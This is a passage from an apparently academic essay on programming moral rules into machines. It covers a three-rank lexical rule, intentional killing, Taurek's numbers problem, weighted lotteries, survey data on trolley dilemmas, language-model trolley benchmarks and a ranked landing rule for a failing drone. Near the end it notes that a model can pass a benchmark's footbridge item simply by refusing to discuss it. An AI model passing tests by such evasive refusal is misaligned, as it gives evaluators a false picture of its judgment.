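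Sarmiento and colleagues don't claim to settle such questions. They want the inquiry into causes to be purely factual and to come before any decision about responsibility. They also leave for later work the important case in which one event prevents another. Their definition can show that the collision caused the trolley to stop, but not yet that it saved the five, who survive because a second collision never occurs.

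### Can the distinction be defined at all?

The table shows the results of the main tests for Ned and Ian. Some of Ian's results, and both results for the causal rule, are worked out here from the definitions.

| Test | Ned's turn | Ian's shove |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the 2009 program, double effect | intentional | intentional |
| Label in the 2009 program, triple effect | not intentional | intentional |
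| Counterfactual with the man removed | intentional | intentional |
| Causal model, hitting and dying separate | not intentional | not intentional |
| Causal model, hitting and dying combined | intentional | intentional |
| Causal rule, with the crash as one event | intentional | intentional |

A critic can argue from this that "intentional killing" is too unclear to program. People who disagree about Ned can discuss the details, but programmers must give a machine a definition before the case arises. If small changes in the description reverse the answer, two machines with the same moral rule could act in opposite ways.

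Berreby and colleagues would reply that much of the inconsistency comes from writing a new program for every case. With one description of how trolleys and people behave, and one rule for means, a machine at least treats similar cases alike. They also argue that programming a moral theory exposes ambiguities in it, and Dietz Saldanha and colleagues expect attempts at machine ethics to help clear up ambiguities in human ethics. For example, the disagreement between the two versions of triple effect is much easier to see in code than in a discussion of what Ned has in mind.

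Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that intention is no more problematic than causation or blame, which also depend on the choice of model. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intention is uniquely obscure, but it helps a designer less, because a designer has to choose one model and install it.

The most practical reply is to fix a convention in advance. A standard for such machines could, for example, count any collision the machine expects to be fatal as a killing, and bar programmers from dividing it further. Every machine that followed the standard would then rule out both Ned's turn and Ian's shove. The convention would sometimes give bad results, but courts still use many legal definitions that do the same.

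This may not solve the problem, because the definition based on preferences is also circular. It derives an agent's intentions from its preferences, but the second rank makes those preferences depend on its intentions. The calculation for Ned avoids the circle by assuming that he cares only about the number of deaths. A machine that follows the three-rank rule has other preferences too, so its designer would have to calculate its intentions from a simpler set of preferences than the ones it acts on.

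Working out what an agent intends can also be slow, because a program has to search for a set of outcomes and then check all the smaller sets inside it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists consider intractable. They expect it to be manageable in practice, because only a few outcomes usually matter to an agent, and the work grows much more slowly when their number has a fixed limit.

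These replies show that a programmer can define intentional killing consistently, but not that the definition will be right. A designer who adopts the convention that every fatal collision is one event sides with double effect against Kamm, and needs a moral reason for that choice because the formal methods work equally well with either view.

### One label against any number of lives

Under the three-rank rule, a doubtful label matters just as much with five million people on the main track as with five, whereas under most decision rules it would matter less as the stakes rose. If Ned's turn counts as an intentional killing (*K* = 1), it is worse than watching on the second rank, and the number of people he could save doesn't affect the decision. If it doesn't count as one (*K* = 0), the options tie on that rank, and he must throw the switch because doing so saves more lives.

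Under a weighted sum with the weights used earlier, whether Ned should throw the switch depends on the label when five people are on the main track, but with 13 people he should throw it under either label. Under the lexical order, a mistake about intention can change what he should do no matter how many people are on the main track.

The definition gives an especially awkward result in one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's variations, where the side track has no loop but the man on it is planning to blow up ten other people. If Hank throws the switch, only the man dies. If he does nothing, the five and the ten all die. If Hank does nothing but the man's death is held fixed, six people still die. If the rescue of the five is held fixed instead, ten die. Only holding both fixed brings the number down to one, so by the definition Hank intends both to save the five and to kill the man.

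The second rank then forbids Hank to throw the switch, and fifteen people die. If the man were innocent, his death would be a side effect and the rule would require Hank to throw the switch. The rule thus protects the would-be bomber but not an innocent man, because the bomber's death does more good. A designer could exempt people who threaten others, or have the program record only the intention to save the five, but would have to make either change before Hank reaches the switch.

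## One dose of medicine and the count of lives saved

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines that he has one supply of a life-saving drug and that six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek took the case from Foot. Unlike the trolley cases, it doesn't require the rescuer to kill anyone to save the larger group.

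Somebody dies whichever way the rescuer uses the drug, and neither way involves an intentional killing. Under the three-rank rule, the choice therefore depends only on the number of lives saved, and the rescuer must divide the drug among the five. Taurek denies that the rescuer must do this and says he would flip a coin. If he is right, the third rank is mistaken even when nothing else complicates the choice.

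### Which options the last rank compares

The third rank compares only the options that tie for best on the first two. Suppose a doctor's single dose can save either two patients who need half each or five who need a fifth each. The doctor could also kill a healthy visitor and use his body to make enough medicine for all seven.

| Option | Anyone dies (*D*) | Intentional killing (*K*) | Saved (*S*) | All deaths (*N*) |
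|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the two | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Treating the five | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Killing the visitor | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

All three options tie on the first rank. The second rules out killing the visitor, so the third compares saving two lives with saving five and selects treating the five. Killing the visitor would save the most people and lead to the fewest deaths, but the second rank excludes that option before the third compares lives saved. If the dose were spoiled, the doctor would have to let all seven patients die.

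The count treats strangers and friends alike and ignores who owns the drug. Taurek says the five would be murderers if they attacked David and took a drug that belonged to him. The three-rank rule would still require a machine to take it from him. The five need only the drug, so David's death would be a side effect and not an intentional killing. A designer who agrees with Taurek would have to add a rule about property or rights and rank it above the count.

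If the choice is between David and one stranger, the counts are equal and the rule doesn't decide between them. Pereira and Saptawijaya's clause for equal numbers doesn't either, because it only compares a rescue with doing nothing. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that a coin toss has no drawback in such a case and gives both people a chance. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, says that Kamm thinks the rescuer must give them equal chances, whereas Scanlon would let the rescuer simply pick. For a machine, a random draw is safer, because a program that "simply picks" may take the first name on its list every time, and then patients whose names come late in the alphabet would always lose.

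### Losses that do not add up

In one argument, Taurek thinks that if David were his friend, he could give David the whole dose without doing anything wrong. But merely preferring David could hardly cancel a real duty to save five lives. If the five had a contract for the drug, for example, liking David would not release Taurek from it. He concludes that he had no duty to save the five in the first place.

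He also asks for whom the five deaths would be worse. They would be worse for each of the five, but David's death would be worse for David. Taurek denies that either outcome is simply worse, because each of the five would lose one life, just as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Likewise, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five from one room rather than one from another, because the five together are worth more to him. But his concern for people depends on what each of them stands to lose. If he could save either five people or one, he would therefore prefer to toss a coin, giving each of the six a fifty per cent chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side. Sanders extends the coin toss to a choice between one person and ten billion.

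Parfit replies that the argument from friendship depends on David being the rescuer's own friend. Most people think they may save a friend because they would otherwise lose that friend. A rescuer who would lose nothing either way doesn't have this excuse, so the permission to save a friend doesn't show that anyone may save a stranger instead of five people.

Parfit points out that fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one, which Taurek never denies. Parfit argues that there is also more suffering when fifty people have one headache each, even though nobody feels all of it. He then uses the appeal to equality against Taurek, arguing that a rescuer who saves the larger group gives every person the same weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

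Parfit is right that a total can grow without anyone experiencing the total. Taurek can accept this and still deny that the larger total matters more morally. Parfit recognizes that this may be what Taurek means, and replies that apart from C. S. Lewis he can think of nobody else who believes it. That reply shows that the view is unusual but doesn't refute it. Giving each person equal weight doesn't settle the matter either, because a coin toss also treats all six people alike.

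### What the extra person changes

Kamm and Scanlon wanted to defend saving the larger number without adding up losses. Doggett explains their argument with an example. A rescuer has one dose of medicine. Alan needs all of it, and Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan is in danger, the rescuer must save him. If Bob is in danger too, the reasons for saving them balance, so the rescuer may save either. If Christine is also in danger and the rescuer may still save Alan, Scanlon argues, she can complain that the choice is exactly what it would have been without her. Her life matters as much as theirs, so it must at least break the tie.

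Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, examines this method of comparing people in pairs. Each person on the smaller side balances one person on the larger side, and anyone left over helps decide whom to save.

Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference under Taurek's view, because a rescuer who saves Bob must now save her as well. He then adds a fourth person, Diane, to Bob and Christine's side. Kamm and Scanlon already required the rescuer to save that side, so adding her changes only who is rescued. So their view allows a person to count fully without changing which side the rescuer must choose. But Diane has much less to complain about than Christine, since the rescuer must already save her side.

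Doggett's other objection is harder to answer. Fred and George will both die without medicine, and there is enough for only one of them. George needs slightly less than Fred, and the leftover medicine would save Helga's finger. If any additional reason breaks a tie, the rescuer must save George, and Fred loses his chance of living for the sake of Helga's finger. Kamm and Doggett both think the rescuer may save Fred. Kamm then has to explain why Christine's life breaks the tie but Helga's finger doesn't. Doggett suspects that people call a loss "big enough" only when they have already decided that it should break the tie.

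The three-rank rule gives the verdict they want because it counts only lives, and one life is at stake on each side. But it gives the same verdict if Helga would lose her legs, and Doggett thinks the rescuer ought to save her and George in that case. A fourth rank for injuries would correct this but give the wrong verdict in the finger case, since even the smallest difference breaks a tie in a lexical order.

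Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that Scanlon's argument combines Bob's and Christine's claims after all. In a later article, Otsuka warns against dismissing Taurek's position as too strange to take seriously, because it grows out of a common unease about adding together different people's claims. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, still treats the problem as open and quotes Scanlon's later admission that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved it.

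### Choosing before the names are known

*Save the Five* tries to persuade Taurek's supporters from a premise they already accept, that we should improve one person's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else. In its example, six people are numbered 1 to 6, and someone rolled a die yesterday. The person whose number came up is going to a small island and the other five to a larger one. The rescuer has one ship and doesn't know the result.

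The rescuer can arrange to save person 1 either if the die shows 1, a chance of 1/6, or if it shows any other number, a chance of 5/6. The second is clearly better and affects nobody else. The same reasoning applies to each of the other five people. Together, these six choices amount to sending the ship to the larger island, which is certain to save five people.

Taurek accepts something similar for shared resources. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful at the south end. He says the captain may well have a duty to go north if everyone with a claim on the ship could have agreed in advance to a policy of saving the larger group. People who don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts improve their own chances of rescue by agreeing to it. But if most of the islanders already live in the north, the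 few in the south have no such reason to agree.

*Save the Five* asks how much a rescuer must know before the duty to save the larger group disappears. Learning that the person on the small island comes second alphabetically is surely not enough. Learning a name or seeing a photograph doesn't seem to be enough either. Perhaps detailed knowledge of all six lives would be enough, but then Taurek's view would no longer apply to strangers, for whom he proposed it.

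This is probably the best argument for the third rank in a machine, because its designer chooses the rule before anyone is in danger and the machine will usually know little about the people it rescues. But it doesn't quite answer the islanders in the south. Suppose David was born with a condition that always requires a full dose. He was never equally likely to be one of the five, and whenever supplies run short, they will get the dose instead of him. He could fairly ask the hospital to keep a larger stock, even if that doesn't entitle him to the dose when five others need it.

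### Giving the smaller group a chance

A weighted lottery gives each group a chance in proportion to its size, so David has a 1/6 chance and the other five have a 5/6 chance. The philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed a version called the individualist lottery, which draws one person's name from all six. The rescuer saves that person and anyone else the rest of the drug can save, so all five live if any of their names is drawn.

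| Method | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the larger group | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1.67 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

On average, the lottery leads to less than one more death than saving the larger group. With *n* people against one, it leads to an average of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) extra deaths, compared with (*n* − 1)/2 for a coin toss. With fifty against one, the averages are 0.96 extra deaths for the lottery and 24.5 for the coin toss.

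Even so, one time in six the rescuer would have to tell five people that they must die because of a draw. In a passage that Doggett quotes, Scanlon argues that the comparison with Bob has already taken full account of Alan's claim, so there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" with a lottery. Parfit similarly argues that it is David's misfortune to be on the smaller side, and that making the outcome depend on more luck only moves the misfortune to somebody else. Hirose, in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases*, objects that rescuers should distribute survival itself, not chances of it. By contrast, *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) argues that people who reject consequentialism should prefer the coin to the individualist lottery if they must use one of them.

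Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks we need not choose between numbers and equal chances, because both matter. Cohen, in *Don't Count on Taurek*, classes such views as ones on which numbers partly count. A rescuer who held one could toss a coin between saving 1,000 people and saving 1,001, but save the five rather than David without a toss. The third rank gives the 1,000 no chance, because saving the other group saves one more life.

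A designer could soften this by treating counts within one per cent of each other as tied. But then 990 would tie with 1,000, and 1,000 with 1,010, while 1,010 would still rank above 990. The rule would no longer produce a consistent order, so the designer would need another instruction for choosing among all three.

### What a head count leaves out

Suppose the dose can save either a 20-year-old, who would probably live another 60 years, or two 85-year-olds, who would probably live another five years each. Under the third rank, the dose goes to the two 85-year-olds, which saves about ten years of life instead of 60. Many people would find that hard to accept, and some plans for vaccine shortages put the young first for this reason.

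There is also a good case for ignoring how many years each person has left. *Save the Five* describes the common intuition that a rescuer choosing between two people need not save the healthier one who will live longer. Taurek compares a policy of saving the larger number to one that puts people with high IQs first, and says that neither shows equal concern for everyone. His comparison seems unfair as a criticism of counting heads, which gives nobody extra weight for personal qualities, but it fits a policy of counting years fairly well. People who are poor or disabled often have shorter life expectancies, so such a policy would regularly put them last.

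A designer might compromise by counting years only when the options save equal numbers of people. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, argue against using secondary considerations to break ties. They have a point, because under this compromise one extra month of expected life would decide which of two patients lives, yet even 60 extra years would be ignored if the other option saved one more person. If years matter, they should count from the start. Otherwise, a lottery is a fairer way to break ties.

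The chance of rescue is much harder to leave out. If the drug has a 90 per cent chance of curing David and a 10 per cent chance of curing each of the five, treating him saves 0.9 lives on average and treating them saves 0.5. A machine that counted the people it treated would choose the five, although most or all of them would probably die anyway. The best argument for ignoring chances applies when they differ only slightly. Medical forecasts are rough, and a patient with a 79 per cent chance could reasonably object to losing every time to one with 80. These are reasons to round the estimates, but they don't justify assuming that every treatment works.

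Counting lives saved also ignores who caused the danger. *Utility and the survival lottery* raises this problem for the philosopher John Harris's proposed lottery, which would select healthy people to die so that their organs could save others. A member could eat rich food without worrying about his heart, since he could get a new one from a healthier person. The second rank rules out that lottery, but any policy that rescues people regardless of how they came to be in danger gives them less reason to be careful.

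This is a weak reason to change the count in cases of ordinary carelessness. People already have strong reasons to avoid dangers that might kill them, and letting someone die for overeating would be grossly disproportionate. But suppose five arsonists have trapped themselves in a burning house with the woman who lives there, and a rescue machine can reach either her or them. Under the third rank, the machine would save the arsonists. A designer could make an exception for people who deliberately endanger others, but a machine arriving at a fire would seldom have information about who started it.

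## What people and language models choose in these dilemmas

Pereira and Saptawijaya checked their programs against the majority verdict in each of John Mikhail's six trolley cases. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which Mikhail co-authored, gives percentages for versions of four of those cases. About 5,000 visitors to the Moral Sense Test website took part between September 2003 and January 2004. They came from 120 countries, but most were American. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control case and judged whether the act was morally permissible. The percentages use only the first case each visitor saw, so earlier answers could not influence the results.

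| Agent | What the agent does to save five people | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise (Bystander) | turns a train toward one man | 89% |
| Frank (Footbridge) | shoves a heavy man in front of it | 11% |
| Ned (Loop) | turns it onto a loop, where a man's body slows it | 56% |
| Oscar (Man-in-front) | turns it toward a heavy object with a man in front | 72% |

The three-rank rule matches the majority's judgements about Denise, Frank and Oscar. Double effect counts Ned's killing as intentional, so the rule forbids a turn that 56 per cent of these visitors accepted. Pereira and Saptawijaya list Ned's case, Loop, as one in which most people reject the rescue. Most of these visitors accepted it, which supports Wright's complaint that Pereira and Saptawijaya reported near-even splits as simple verdicts.

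As in the bomber cases, the claim that intentional killing is worse is weaker than the claim that the ban on it has absolute priority. A survey in which five lives are always at stake can test only the weaker claim.

The gap of 78 points between Denise and Frank is little evidence even for the weaker claim, because Frank also touches his victim and creates a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. The gap is 16 points between Ned and Oscar, who both throw a switch and whose cases differ only in whether hitting the man is a means or a side effect.

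The difference between the two cases nearly disappeared when the same person judged both in one session. Only 5.8 per cent gave different answers, perhaps because the two texts look so alike. Hauser and colleagues later wrote to people who had rejected Ned's turn or accepted Oscar's and asked them about the other case, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 33 per cent accepted Oscar's turn and rejected Ned's. The other two thirds did not draw the distinction that double effect makes, even though they had been chosen because their first answer fitted it.

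The control cases offered a way to avoid any death with no drawback, and only 2.7 per cent of visitors thought it permissible to choose a death instead. This result fits ranking "no death" first, but it also fits any rule that counts deaths against an action.

### Contact and omission

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) compared the effect of intention with the effects of two other differences between scenarios. On the same website, 332 people rated harmful acts and omissions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). There were 18 pairs of scenarios, and the two scenarios in each pair differed in one respect. The table shows how much lower people rated the scenario they were expected to find worse. The averages are simple means of the published differences.

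| What makes one case worse | Range over six pairs | Average | Boxcar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting instead of failing to act | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Harm as a means instead of a side effect | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Physical contact instead of none | 0.10 to 1.07 | 0.47 | 1.07 |

People rated intended harm worse in all six pairs, and none of those differences is likely to be due to chance. But on average, ratings differed about twice as much between acting and failing to act, a distinction the three-rank rule does not include.

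People's ratings of the boxcar cases only partly match the rule. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge to slow a boxcar. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. People rated Evan's act half a point lower than Dennis's, as the rule's second rank, no intentional killing, would suggest. But they rated Frank, who pushes the man himself, more than a full point below Evan, although the rule treats the two alike because both kill one man as a means.

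Jeff can pull a lever to stop a man from falling in front of the boxcar, but if the man falls, his body will save five people. On the usual view Jeff kills nobody by doing nothing, so the rule requires him to let the man fall, while it forbids Evan to drop him. People rated Jeff's omission only 0.70 points higher than Evan's act on a seven-point scale, which is a small difference between something the rule requires and something it forbids.

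Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 dilemmas from earlier research and found that people's judgments depend on whether the harm is intended, whether the agent uses personal force (force applied to the victim's body), whether the harm was avoidable, and who benefits from it. Who benefits makes no difference under the rule, so killing a bystander as a side effect of saving oneself and four friends ranks as high as doing so to save five strangers.

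It is also unclear why people give a lower rating. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* points out that people may approve less of a killing because they feel more resistance to the harm, less drawn to the benefit, or both. The three-rank rule allows only the first explanation, because it keeps the value of five lives constant and places a ban on intentional killing above it.

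### The same order in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website best known for its questions about self-driving cars. They looked at drawings of Bystander, Loop and Footbridge and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged over countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice one person in Bystander, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. In every country, people chose the sacrifice most often in Bystander and least often in Footbridge.

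Bystander and Loop both involve a switch and no physical force, and the gap between them was similar around the world. This is good evidence that people widely regard killing as a means as worse, although the gap was small. The gap between Loop and Footbridge, which involves physical force, was about twice as large and varied much more from country to country.

The 51 per cent for Footbridge is much higher than the 11 per cent who accepted Frank's shove. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that younger generations accept such sacrifices more often, and estimate that young, college-educated men made up a third of their own sample. In the earlier survey, 21 per cent of people under 20 accepted the shove, compared with 6 per cent of people in their fifties. Even that youngest group was far below 51 per cent, so the way the website recruited people or presented the choice probably also contributed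 to the difference. The earlier survey would strongly support a designer who wants the second rank to reflect public opinion, but the website's results would offer almost no support.

*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) reports an experiment in 45 countries that varied intention and personal force separately. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in all 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice someone in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Personal force lowered approval in the Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries. Earlier American research had found that force matters more when the agent also intends the harm, but the evidence for that combined effect was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern groups. The experiment's best-supported universal finding is therefore about personal force,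 which the three-rank rule doesn't mention.

Awad and colleagues suggest that basic cognitive processes explain the common order. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* accepts that the order is common but objects that Awad and colleagues give no evidence for this explanation. It also notes that people in Eastern countries accept sacrifice less often.

Awad and colleagues link such differences to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. In countries where this is hard, fewer people chose to sacrifice someone in each of the three cases, with correlations across countries between 0.56 and 0.67. Other research has found that people trust someone less if that person endorses such sacrifices, and an unpopular opinion is riskier where friends are hard to replace. If this explanation is right, some people reject Ian's shove partly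 because accepting it would make them look untrustworthy, which is not a reason to think the shove wrong.

### How many soldiers for one civilian

A researcher has to vary what an intentional killing achieves to find out whether people give the ban on it absolute priority. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) does this with a dilemma about war.

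Country A is certain to defeat country B, but must decide how. If it fights only B's army, 6 million drafted soldiers from both sides will die, but almost no civilians will. If it bombs cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose a plan in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. The bombing works by demoralizing the population, so the civilians' deaths are a means to B's surrender.

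The three-rank rule selects either the plan with no bombing or the plan that kills all 4 million civilians, never one in between. Somebody dies under every plan, so the first rank doesn't separate them. If the second rank protects only people who threaten nobody, any bombing violates it, and the rule selects the plan with no bombing. If the second rank also covers soldiers, arguably every plan involves intentional killing, so they all tie. The third rank then selects the plan with the fewest total deaths, which is the one that kills all the civilians.

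Guzmán and colleagues gave 21 scenarios of this kind to 1,745 American adults. The number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7. Everyone answered all 21 scenarios twice, once with both groups unwilling to take part in the war and once with either the civilians or the soldiers willing. Seventy-one per cent of people chose an intermediate plan in at least one round.

When both the soldiers and the civilians were unwilling, 14 per cent of people refused to bomb any civilians in all 21 scenarios, as a lexical ban on killing them would require. Another 17 per cent always chose the maximum bombing, and 6 per cent switched between none and the maximum. The remaining 64 per cent chose an intermediate level of bombing at least once. The share who always refused rose to 36 per cent when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 9 per cent when the civilians had supported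 the war.

People also accepted more bombing when each civilian death saved more soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answers, and for unwilling soldiers and civilians it comes very close to this:

`rightness = √(0.61 × civilians spared) + √(0.39 × soldiers saved)`

The plan with the highest rightness is the one an average respondent would choose. Civilians count for more than soldiers, but neither group has absolute priority. If each civilian death saves 1.2 soldiers, rightness is highest when A carries out about 43 per cent of the possible bombing. If each saves three soldiers, it is highest at about 66 per cent. Under a lexical ban, A would do no bombing in either case. A weighted sum without the square roots would switch from no bombing to maximum bombing at some ratio, but few people followed either pattern.

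The compromises were not careless answers. In the version with unwilling soldiers and civilians, 59 per cent of those who compromised never contradicted themselves across all 21 scenarios, meaning that their later choices never reversed a preference shown by their earlier ones. Simulated people who answered at random contradicted themselves a median of 61 times.

These results count against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, in which a quick emotional reaction rules out harming the bystander, slower reasoning adds up the lives, and the mind has no way to compromise between the two. Saptawijaya and Pereira compared their integrity constraint to an immediate refusal of this kind. In the war dilemma, most people's refusal did not work like a constraint, because they partly gave it up when refusing would have let enough people die.

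Greene answered that his model doesn't rule out compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) said he had missed their main point, that his model cannot produce compromises as consistent as these. For the three-rank rule, the compromises matter more than this dispute, and both sides accept that they occur.

Even in the six scenarios that offered only the two extremes, more people chose to bomb as the number of soldiers saved per civilian rose. This weakens one objection a defender of absolute priority could make, that offering a range of plans invites people to pick something in the middle. A better objection is that war may be special, because people are used to the idea that armies kill. But *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* reports that people in trolley cases were also readier to act when more lives were at stake, both at the switch and on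 the footbridge.

*Resource-rational moral judgment* suggests that people may rely on a general rule when the stakes are low, because following one takes little effort, and think harder about consequences or fairness when the stakes are high. If so, someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may not follow the same rule when five million lives are at stake.

Most people in this sample were prepared to trade the lives of bystanders for a sufficient benefit. The 14 per cent who never bombed civilians may hold an absolute view, although a ratio of seven soldiers to one civilian is not a very severe test.

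### Reasons people could not give

Hauser and colleagues asked people who had accepted Denise's turn but rejected Frank's shove to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases as the basis of the judgment. After they excluded blank answers and answers that added facts to the story, only 30 per cent of the explanations were sufficient. For the cases of Ned and Oscar, 3 of 23 explanations were sufficient.

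Cushman and colleagues found that people could explain some of their distinctions much better than others. People gave a sufficient explanation for 81 per cent of the pairs that contrasted acting with failing to act and 60 per cent of those about physical contact, but only 32 per cent of those about means and side effects. For another 17 per cent of the pairs about means and side effects, people denied any moral difference between two acts they had just rated differently.

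Supporters of double effect can find this encouraging, because if people who have never heard of the doctrine follow it without being able to state it, philosophers did not simply invent it. But ordinary people often construct a principle after the fact to fit a gut reaction, and Cushman and Greene (2011) suggest that philosophers may be doing much the same thing when they adjust a principle until it fits their intuitions about cases.

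The contact pairs make it hard to treat popular judgment as proof that the second rank, no intentional killing, is right. People rated pushing a man worse than dropping him with a lever about as reliably as they rated harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, yet they were reluctant to defend contact as a moral principle when they saw it stated. If a pattern in people's ratings were enough to justify the second rank, it would also justify a rank for "no pushing". Anyone who wants to accept the second rank but reject a rank for "no pushing" needs an argument for why intention matters that doesn't rest on surveys, such as Quinn's.

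Surveys can refute a claim that the rule is just common-sense morality written down. They can also help predict whether the public would accept a machine that follows the rule, but only roughly, because Hauser and colleagues studied what people judge to be right, not what they would do. Most of the questions were about whether an action is permissible, so the answers don't show how many people think Denise must turn the train, as the rule requires.

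### Language models on the footbridge

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models endorsed throwing the lever in the standard trolley case and one declined to choose. In the footbridge case, six rejected pushing the man, one declined to choose, and Google's Gemini endorsed pushing him. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would answer.

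The paper concludes that the models reproduced the moral significance people attach to personal force and intention. The two cases can't separate those factors, for the same reason that Denise's and Frank's can't. A tester would have to use a pair like Ned's and Oscar's to find out whether a model distinguishes means from side effects, and raise the number of people on the main track to find out whether it gives that distinction priority.

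Agreement between models and people also adds little support for the rule, because language models learn from human writing, which contains much discussion of trolley problems. When seven models endorse pulling the lever, their answers therefore reflect shared sources more than independent judgment.

The agreement is far from complete. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models with questions adapted from a psychological scale of utilitarian attitudes. The models' preferences were consistent but differed markedly from those of ordinary people. Most models also did not fully match any established moral theory. Larger models tended to be closer to human judgments.

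*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) used a much wider range of trolley problems, with victims that include a best friend, five lobsters and five sentient robots. It compared general-purpose models with models from the same companies that reason step by step before answering. The reasoning models were more decisive and gave more structured justifications, but they did not always agree more closely with the majority of people.

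The wording of a question can make a model seem to hold a moral view it doesn't have. A model that tends to answer "no" to any question will seem to favour inaction if asked whether Hank should throw the switch, and to favour saving the five if asked whether he should leave it alone. A tester who asks only the first question can't tell whether a "no" reflects a view about killing or a habit of saying no. *OMIT the Action* (2026) is about measuring omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions, in a way that doesn't depend on such wording.

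The closest test of a lexical rule is *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark that gives models a list of moral rules to follow strictly in order of priority. It also presents the same dilemmas without a list. In its footbridge example, the first rule prohibits direct physical harm to humans and the second requires minimizing the number of people harmed. These rules correspond roughly to the second and third ranks, no intentional killing and most lives saved. A model that follows the list cannot push the large person.

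"Direct physical harm" is not the same as intentional killing, and the list doesn't specify whether turning a trolley toward someone counts as direct. Two models could therefore both follow the list and give different answers about Hank. The test also measures how well a model follows a ranking that someone else has chosen. A high score would show that the model can apply a lexical rule, which is useful to a designer, but not that it would adopt one unprompted.

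*CORDA* treats a refusal to answer as a choice of whatever happens if nobody acts. This is realistic for a machine that controls a switch, since the trolley keeps moving if the machine does nothing. It also means that a model can pass the footbridge example by refusing to discuss it. The same refusal in Bystander would count as letting five people die, so a tester needs both cases to distinguish a model that follows the ban on intentional killing from one that avoids the subject.

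## Ranked rules in a failing aircraft and an automated car

An unmanned aircraft is running out of fuel and can't find a safe place to land. It can come down in a field with overhead power lines, in a field with people in it, or on an empty public road. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a program they wrote that makes this choice with a ranked list of concerns.

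In ordinary flight the program uses stored plans that follow the Rules of the Air, which tell pilots, for example, which way to turn to avoid a collision. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical. The program uses the list only when it has no plan left or has tried one that isn't working. It then gets new options from a separate route planner, which labels each option with the concerns it might violate. The program chooses the option with the least serious violations.

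### Where to land

The four general concerns, from most to least serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage the aircraft and not to damage property. Designers turn these into specific concerns for each phase of a flight and rank them, with higher numbers for worse violations.

| Landing site | Concerns it might violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
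| Field with people | people (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

The program compares the number of violations at each rank, starting with the highest, as Drechsler and Plump's program does. It rules out the field with people first, because only that site has a violation at rank 5. The other two sites have the same number of violations at rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a violation at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

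Infrastructure ranks above the aircraft here, although the general list puts property last. Much of the ranking therefore depends on the designers' judgment about each situation.

This order always selects an action, like the three-rank rule and unlike ACORDA's constraint. Dennis and colleagues call the concerns soft constraints, which the aircraft may violate if it has no better option.

But the program records only whether an option violates a concern, not how badly. Suppose the aircraft must choose between a field with 20 people and a field with one person and some power lines. Either choice violates the concern about people, so the two tie at rank 5. The power lines then count against the second field, and the aircraft comes down in the field with 20 people. The three-rank rule would choose the field with one person, because its last rank counts lives. A designer could repair the program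 by ranking the number of people at risk directly below the concern about people.

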